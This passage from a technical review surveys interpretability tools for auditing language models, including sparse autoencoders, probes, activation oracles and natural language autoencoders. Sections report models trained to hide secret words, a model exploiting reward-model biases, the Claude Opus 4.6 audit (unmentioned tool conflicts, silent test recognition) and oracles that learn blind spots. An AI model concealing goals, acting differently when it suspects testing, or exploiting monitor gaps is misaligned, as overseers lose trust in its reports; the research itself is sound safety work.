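The activations must also be on the scale that the SAE takes as input. McDougall and colleagues divided the activations by a fixed number during training, then adjusted the finished SAE so that users could give it unscaled activations. They also folded the subtraction of b into the encoder's constants. Anyone who rescales the activations or subtracts b again will get wrong scores.

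The four-latent example shows how to detect such mistakes. The error in this table is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, divided by the squared distance between the activation and b.

| Mistake | Activation | TopK keeps | TopK error | JumpReLU keeps | JumpReLU error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | 3 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| Scale is doubled | (8, 10) | 3 | 0.03% | 1, 2, 3 | 100% |
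| Wrong layer | (−3, 4) | 4 | 36% | 4 | 36% |

Doubling the scale of the activations triples the number of active latents in a JumpReLU autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder still picks the right latent and has almost no error, but that latent's activity more than doubles. When the activations come from the wrong layer, the number of active latents looks normal and only the error shows the problem. Researchers should therefore check both the number of active latents and the error.

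Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured a mismatch on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one SAE on single-token activations and another on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Their error measure is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, so an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

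| SAE trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Turn averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

An error of 1.799 is an obvious failure, but 0.355 might look acceptable to someone who didn't know what to expect. The supplier should therefore include the normal error and number of active latents for a sample text.

The sample should resemble the text under study, since the number of active latents can depend on the text. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) built an SAE to use more latents for more complex texts, from 103 to 394 in one example. Even a TopK SAE can have fewer than k active latents, because it sets negative scores to zero. Yao, Zhang and Du found that this often happened in their tests with k = 640.

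### When a small error is misleading

An SAE can have a tiny overall error and still miss much of what an activation contains. In many models, a few extremely large values make activations vary mostly along one direction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of the rest still explains 99.97% of the total.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The gap is smaller in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share is about 2.1 times higher outside that direction than overall.

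A researcher with read access and the decoder can find the main direction from recorded activations and measure the error outside it. Leaving out the first token, where the largest values often occur, is simpler but less reliable. Doing so reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### What the descriptions rest on

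An outside researcher needs several files to use an SAE and check the results:

| Supplied file | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Encoder matrix and biases | Computing the scores |
| Thresholds, or the value of k | Deciding which latents are active |
| Latent descriptions | Interpreting the active latents |
| Texts behind each description | Checking the descriptions |
| Decoder matrix and bias | Measuring the reconstruction error |

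For a width of 8,192 and 131,072 latents, the encoder matrix has about 1.07 billion entries, which take up 2.1 GB at two bytes each. The decoder matrix is the same size.

A sparse autoencoder can encode a single activation, but writing and testing a description of a latent takes many texts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), giving GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a latent was most active and asking it to describe what they had in common. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages that didn't. They scored the description by the share of passages for which the second copy correctly predicted whether the latent was active.

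Finding enough passages for a rare latent can take a lot of computation. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000, collecting 50 examples requires processing about 5 million tokens. The supplier can do this once for all latents, but users then depend on the supplier's choice of texts.

A latent's description can be wrong or too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. A researcher with read access could catch both errors by writing texts that do and don't fit the description and checking which ones activate the latent.

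### Do latents make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help researchers detect properties they can already name. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might need less training data or be less affected by mislabelled examples.

The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline appeared on a front page, or whether a sentence is grammatical. They recorded last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded them with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection. They also repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

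Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The competing methods, which used the original activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Ten settings were tried for each of these methods.

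They called their comparison a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The difference measures what a researcher would gain from having SAEs.

Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. Someone who selected on validation data would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with the ordinary probe. Selecting on test data would hide this loss, because adding another method can never lower the best test score.

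With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions did not change the conclusion:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain |
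| Label noise | Wrong training labels, from 0% to 50% | SAE probe worse on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | SAE probe often worse |

With label noise or distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The selection procedure could put SAEs at a disadvantage, since adding several SAE probes creates more chances for one to do well in validation by luck. However, the best SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared them directly with the ordinary methods. The researchers also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which slightly favoured the SAEs.

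The "living room" latent shows one reason for the failures under distribution shift. Its AUROC for detecting the phrase was 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. A probe built on this latent can't recover information that the latent doesn't encode.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes when the probes used each latent's highest activation across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on some of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through attention pooling. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens.

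The study is strong evidence against using the SAEs of 2023 and 2024 as general-purpose detectors, but it did not test later collections such as Gemma Scope 2. Of the eight SAE designs it compared on Gemma-2-2B, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Looking for something unknown

In a position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that such tests measure the wrong thing. They argue that SAEs have failed mainly at detection and succeeded at discovery. In a detection task, the researcher looks for a concept they have already named. In a discovery task, the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants a list of concepts that might answer it, which a probe can't provide.

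Two examples from Kantamneni and colleagues support the reply, although the researchers presented them as evidence that ordinary methods were enough. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar. Many of the sentences that activated it were ungrammatical but labeled "grammatical". Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did.

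In the second example, a latent that separated human from ChatGPT text responded mainly to full stops. This revealed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

The researchers later showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems. To find the second problem this way, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already noticed both problems through the SAE, and confirming a problem is easier than noticing it. They also acknowledge that SAE latents can separate several causes that a single probe combines.

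A search through so many latents will also turn up coincidences. Suppose a researcher compares 8 suspicious transcripts with 8 ordinary ones, and each of 131,072 latents has a 50% chance of being active in any transcript. The chance that a given latent is active in all the suspicious transcripts and none of the ordinary ones is 1 in 65,536, so about two latents would separate the groups perfectly by luck. The researcher therefore needs to test any promising latent on new transcripts. Once the researcher knows which concept to look for, an ordinary probe may detect it better than the latent does.

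### Auditing long transcripts

Anthropic uses SAEs for discovery when it audits its models. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary research notes, its researchers usually start with a transcript that shows worrying behaviour and look for important latents that are active in it. These latents may point to a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts.

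An SAE's output is difficult to read because it lists active latents separately for every token. With 128 active latents per token, a 500-token answer produces 64,000 entries, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE reduces this to about 128 entries. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from word to word but preserves a topic or tone that persists through the turn.

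In one example, a model claims that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active latent described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example by hand to illustrate the difference, but they also ran two tests on 2,000 turns.

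In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a list of latent descriptions and had to pick the matching turn from ten candidates. It was right 95.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE, using each latent's highest activity in the turn, and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE. In the second test, the judge compared both lists with a summary of the turn and chose the turn-averaged list as more complete 79.7% of the time. The ordinary SAE was therefore better for identifying a particular text, while the turn-averaged SAE was better for describing the text's general character.

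Neither test shows that an SAE can reveal something the transcript doesn't. Claude wrote the summaries from the text, so latents score well on the second test by matching what a reader could already see. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would need latents that reveal more than a good summary does.

### Are the latents features of the model?

Exploring a dataset with an SAE only requires latents with accurate descriptions, but explaining the model also requires knowing whether the latents correspond to features that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions.

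When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is discouraging for auditors, since dangerous behaviour is often rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on two real models while keeping parts of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They conclude that good scores on current tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

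The result undermines the descriptions less than it seems to. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. More importantly, the encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and its training was unconstrained in this version. With the encoder's directions fixed at random values instead, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

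SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and compared the latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most of the unstable latents were different ways of reconstructing a single dominant direction in the activations. When the researchers removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents had a match in the affected models.

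A latent's appearance in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has a corresponding feature. A second dictionary from another training run would provide a useful check, and comparing the two requires no access to the model. Measuring a latent's importance does require write access, because the researcher has to put an altered reconstruction back into the running model.

### Public dictionaries and fine-tuned models

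After the negative results on detection, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. It nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, citing a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour. The Qwen models gained a large collection of their own in 2026, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The main public collections are:

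| Collection | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All layers of the two smaller models and some of the largest, mostly base versions |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All layers, base and chat versions |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1: 8B | Base version |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B | All layers, base versions except for Qwen3.5-27B |

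*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another set of sparse autoencoders, for the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. It stated in June that the weights would be released "in the coming months". The licences of the older collections allow wide use. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) lists Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 for both Gemma collections and Apache 2.0 for Llama Scope.

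Public transcoders are also available, which predict an MLP block's output from its input through a few active latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen3. To use them, researchers would need an interface that returns the normalised input to the MLP.

Most of these dictionaries are for base models, while auditors usually study chat models. McDougall and colleagues made their chat SAEs by training the base versions further on conversations. They cite earlier DeepMind results suggesting that most latents keep their meaning in the move from base to chat. A base dictionary may therefore be usable on a chat model, but the researcher should first measure its error there. Even a small increase in error could hide something important. If fine-tuning added a new direction that accounted for 0.5% of the variance, an SAE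 that missed it completely would lose only half a percentage point of explained variance.

The largest model in the table has 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest Qwen3.5 model in the lie-detection tests. For a closed frontier model, researchers would need the developer to train and share an SAE, or would have to train their own. Standard training requires only activations, but it requires many. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens for each SAE, which would amount to 8.2 terabytes of activations at a width of 8,192. Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged SAE on 1.58 million averages, which would take up 26 GB at that width if the interface did the averaging.

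## Can a second language model describe activations in words?

A describer is a language model that takes an activation as part of its input and describes it in ordinary language. It can write any description, while a sparse autoencoder can only point to entries in a fixed dictionary. Describers have uncovered words that researchers had trained models to keep secret, and Anthropic has used them to audit one of its most capable models. But describers also invent details, and some of what they write comes from the prompt or their own general knowledge rather than the activation.

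### Reading from one model and inserting into another

The researcher runs a prompt through the model under study, records some activations and inserts them into a second model, the describer. Inserting them changes the describer's computation, so the researcher needs write access to that model. The studied model runs normally, so read access to it is enough.

A describer usually starts as a copy of the studied model, because a copy already represents information along the same directions. Releasing the describer for a closed model would therefore amount to releasing the model's weights, so the developer would have to host it. The hosted describer could accept activations, or it could take a text and a position and return a description, so the researcher would never need to see the activation.

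There is little evidence on describers built from a different model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, note that a describer from another model family needs a fitted matrix and constant vector to translate the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, cite two earlier studies in which describers interpreted another model's activations. One found that models explained their own computations better than a different model could.

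*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides indirect evidence that sharing weights helps. Qwen3.6-27B, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 on tests of unwanted behaviour. Two larger models trained on the same examples reached 0.684 and 0.647. But those models saw transcripts, not activations, so the comparison doesn't show how well a describer from another family would work.

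Describers transfer more easily between versions of one model. Karvonen and colleagues trained describers on ordinary chat models, then used the same describers on fine-tuned versions of those models without retraining. A researcher studying a closed product built on an open-weight model might get useful results from a public describer trained on the open version.

### Activation oracles

The describers that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, called activation oracles, answer questions about activations. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the three separate question marks is a placeholder for one activation from layer 18 of the studied model. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

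h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), then h has length 5 and v points along (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 9). A recorded activation of (0, 1) would give the same result, because the oracle receives only the direction of v. The scaling mistakes that spoil a sparse autoencoder's output therefore don't affect the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

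- **System prompts.** The activations come from a conversation in which an instruction gave the assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** From the activations of up to 20 neighbouring tokens, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text will do.

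Training computes gradients through the oracle and needs only recorded activations from the studied model. Training took 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

The main tests used models that concealed information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

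Across four such tests, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internals. On one test, a method that didn't use activations beat the oracles. It had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

A text-only method also did better than an activation oracle in the *Introspective Oversight* tests, which covered behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The oracle had a mean AUROC of 0.796, while an outside language model that read only the transcripts had 0.828. The observer scored higher than both, but training it requires fine-tuning the studied model, which goes well beyond read access.

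### Natural language autoencoders

Two of the oracle's three training tasks need questions with known answers, and an auditor has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids both requirements. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close, the text must carry much of the information in the original.

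The training at Anthropic went as follows:

1. **Copy the model.** The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the studied model, and receives the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers up to the one under study.
2. **Teach both to handle summaries.** An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many text fragments. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the fragment's last token, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
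3. **Describe and rebuild.** The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ. The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. **Update both models.** The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely. A KL-divergence penalty helps keep the text readable.

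Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the descriptions reduce it to 0.15, they explain 70% of the variance. The summaries alone brought the models to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8.

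The text may not mean what a human reader thinks it means, even if the reconstruction is good, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

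A phrase that sounds like a report of the model's thoughts is not in itself evidence of thinking, because the verbaliser learned that style from the summaries. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each fragment. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 GPUs a day and a half (576 GPU-hours). Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

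### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it.

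The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence that descriptions can lead to a correct explanation, because the confirmation came from the training data.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate what influenced an output, supported this. A researcher with only read access couldn't have computed these graphs, but could have repeated the "champagne" test.

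The team also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description suggested a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations, but more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

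These rates are useful for comparisons but not as estimates of how often the model recognised a test. With 50 descriptions per response, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. Describing the activations at only 50 tokens can also miss a brief suspicion. On a blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the suspicion appeared in the descriptions.

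*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes closer to providing the correct answers, because it trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its final answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When asked "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", activation oracles did not reliably predict the symbol, and neither did linear probes or the Jacobian lens. The experiment did not include natural language autoencoders, but it is a reason to be cautious about their results on unlabelled transcripts.

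### Finding a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an automated audit of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used tools and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew the biases were a documented phenomenon.

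Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, since they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. However, agents that could search only the pretraining documents found the fictional study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no added advantage. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

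The verbaliser had started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. An activation about chocolate in a recipe might have been enough to make it mention the study, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. The mention helps an auditor whether or not it came from the activation, because the verbaliser's knowledge of the study came from the faulty model. But it doesn't prove that the faulty model was using the idea at that moment.

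### Do descriptions add anything to the prompt?

Li and colleagues had raised this problem in 2025, when they asked whether descriptions contain privileged information, which someone could get only by looking inside the model. They tested a trained describer similar to an activation oracle and an untrained one.

The first experiment used factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate describers, such as what currency is used in a country named in the prompt. On Llama 3.1, the trained describer answered 64% of the questions correctly from activations. The ordinary model, given only the text of the prompt, also scored 64%. On a second model, Ministral, the scores were 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone. Such questions therefore can't show whether a describer reveals anything beyond the prompt.

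The second experiment used a model trained to rebuild the prompt from activations, and the questions were then answered from the rebuilt text. With activations from every token, this method did about as well as the trained describer on most question types. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

The third experiment used facts that only the studied model had been trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people, then gave it prompts about those people. Both describers scored 0% on all six attributes. In a follow-up with ten possible answers per attribute, the describer still scored 0% after being trained on similar biographies. A linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained information that was missing from the describer's answers.

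Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, which used invented people with real favourite foods and sports. Training on all three kinds of task raised accuracy on the open models from about 5% to 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but a describer can't get them by repeating the prompt, which contained only a name.

The secret-word test is clearer evidence against the objection. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran it on four oracles with 20 possible words. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. When they answered in free text, the four oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time, so some of their information must have come from the activations.

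Describers can therefore report information that isn't in the prompt, but a plausible description doesn't prove that they have done so. A researcher with read access can check by giving only the prompt to another capable model and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure progress in training.

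They give two reasons for still preferring descriptions to asking the studied model directly. A follow-up question lets the model draw new inferences from the whole conversation, and a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are reasonable, but the describer could still be making inferences of its own.

### Concepts an oracle learns to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on activations from the model an auditor suspects can make the oracle worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained separate oracles on activations from each version. The table shows the clearest results, which came from the versions that gave helpful hints about their word.

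| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A probe on the failing oracles' own activations still identified the word well above chance, and undoing the oracles' training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in their answers. The oracles had received the information but had learned not to output it, probably because every activation in their training carried a trace of the word, while no correct answer required mentioning it.

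The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their word, and every oracle did worse on these models. The experiment covers one base model and five artificial secrets, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. But a goal that a model pursues in every context, which is the kind of thing an auditor most wants to find, would also leave a trace in every activation.

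Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness. Variance explained measures differences from the mean activation, and the reconstructor can learn anything constant without needing it in the description. Mentioning a feature that never changes therefore doesn't improve the reconstruction. However, the audit of the model with the hidden aim shows that such training doesn't always suppress an important concept.

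Auditors can compare an oracle trained on the suspect model with one trained on an earlier version. They can also fit a probe for any concept they already suspect. Neither check covers a concept that nobody has thought of and both oracles leave out.

### Invented details

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false claims about the text, and further training didn't reduce the rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in descriptions of ordinary text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false details were related to the subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

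True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore trust themes more than details, and repeated claims more than isolated ones. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations hold similar information and could lead the verbaliser to make the same mistake.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to check a description. Deleting a true claim usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims. A researcher with both models and the recorded activation could repeat this test.

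All these tests concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Nobody can directly verify a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The rate of false claims about the text may not predict well how often claims of this kind are false.

### How much confidence does an answer deserve?

Activation oracles nearly always give an answer, even when they lack good grounds for it. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to attach a confidence to each answer, using 6,000 questions per oracle. In one, they asked the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. In another, they sampled 20 answers and used the share that matched the most common one. In a third, called forced choice, they calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 possible words and chose the most probable word.

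The AUROC figures below measure how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

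The stated numbers were no help in judging whether an answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to give higher numbers when it was wrong. Forced choice worked best on every oracle and also found more of the words. The oracles' wrong free-form answers were usually generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when the oracle gave the correct word the highest probability of the 20 candidates.

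Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 56 to 78 percentage points. When confidence was measured by agreement among 20 samples, the gap was 6 to 18 points. Tuning the sampling randomness on five known secret words brought this gap close to the smallest that any setting achieved.

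Forced choice requires a list of possible answers and access to the describer's output probabilities, which a hosted service might not return. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Repeated sampling needs only the describer's text, although the describer has to generate 20 answers instead of one. The auditor can use the results to decide which answers to investigate first. Repeated sampling can't reveal a blind spot, because an oracle that has learned to leave out a concept may leave it out of all 20 answers.

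## How can representations be compared without labels?

Researchers can compare two models, or two layers of one model, by running the same texts through both and checking whether texts that are close together in one are also close together in the other. This requires only the recorded activations, without labels. However, the similarity scores are easy to misread because an uncorrected score can be close to 1 even for two models that have nothing in common.

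### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Researchers can't simply subtract one model's activations from another's. The widths may differ, and even when they match, the 17th number in one model has no particular connection with the 17th in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, avoids the problem by comparing distances:

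1. Give the same N inputs to both systems and record one activation per input.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of activations, which gives N(N − 1)/2 distances.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

For example, a model of width 2 and a model of width 3 might process four words:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 2) | (10, 0, 0) |
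| car | (6, 0) | (0, 30, 0) |
| bus | (6, 3) | (0, 30, 20) |

Four inputs give six distances:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2.0 | 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| car–bus | 3.0 | 2 | 20.0 | 2 |
| cat–car | 6.0 | 3 | 30.0 | 3 |
| dog–bus | 6.1 | 4 | 37.4 | 6 |
| dog–car | 6.3 | 5 | 31.6 | 4 |
| cat–bus | 6.7 | 6 | 36.1 | 5 |

The two models' distances have a correlation of 0.96, and the ranks of those distances have a correlation of 0.83. Model B's distances are five to seven times as large, but overall scale does not affect a correlation. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street layouts of Madison and São Paulo, two cities of very different sizes.

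The calculation never matches a number in A with a number in B, so the models don't need to share coordinates. It can also compare different kinds of systems. According to *Representational maps in the brain*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared brain scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys, using images of animate and inanimate objects. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) adds comparisons between brain activity and behaviour.

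Two language models may split a text into different tokens, so researchers usually compare whole texts, using the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

### Centred kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour overlap

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a matrix with one row per input, containing the first model's activations after subtracting their mean, and let Y be the same for the second model. Then

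CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one number in the first model varies with one number in the second across the inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the four words above score 0.98.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that both models have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the four words score 1, because "cat" and "dog" are nearest to each other in both models, and so are "car" and "bus". With k = 2 the score is 0.75, since the second neighbours of "dog" and "bus" differ.

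The measures ignore different changes to a model's activations. The table assumes ordinary straight-line distances, and rank correlation for RSA.

| Change to one model's activations | RSA | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
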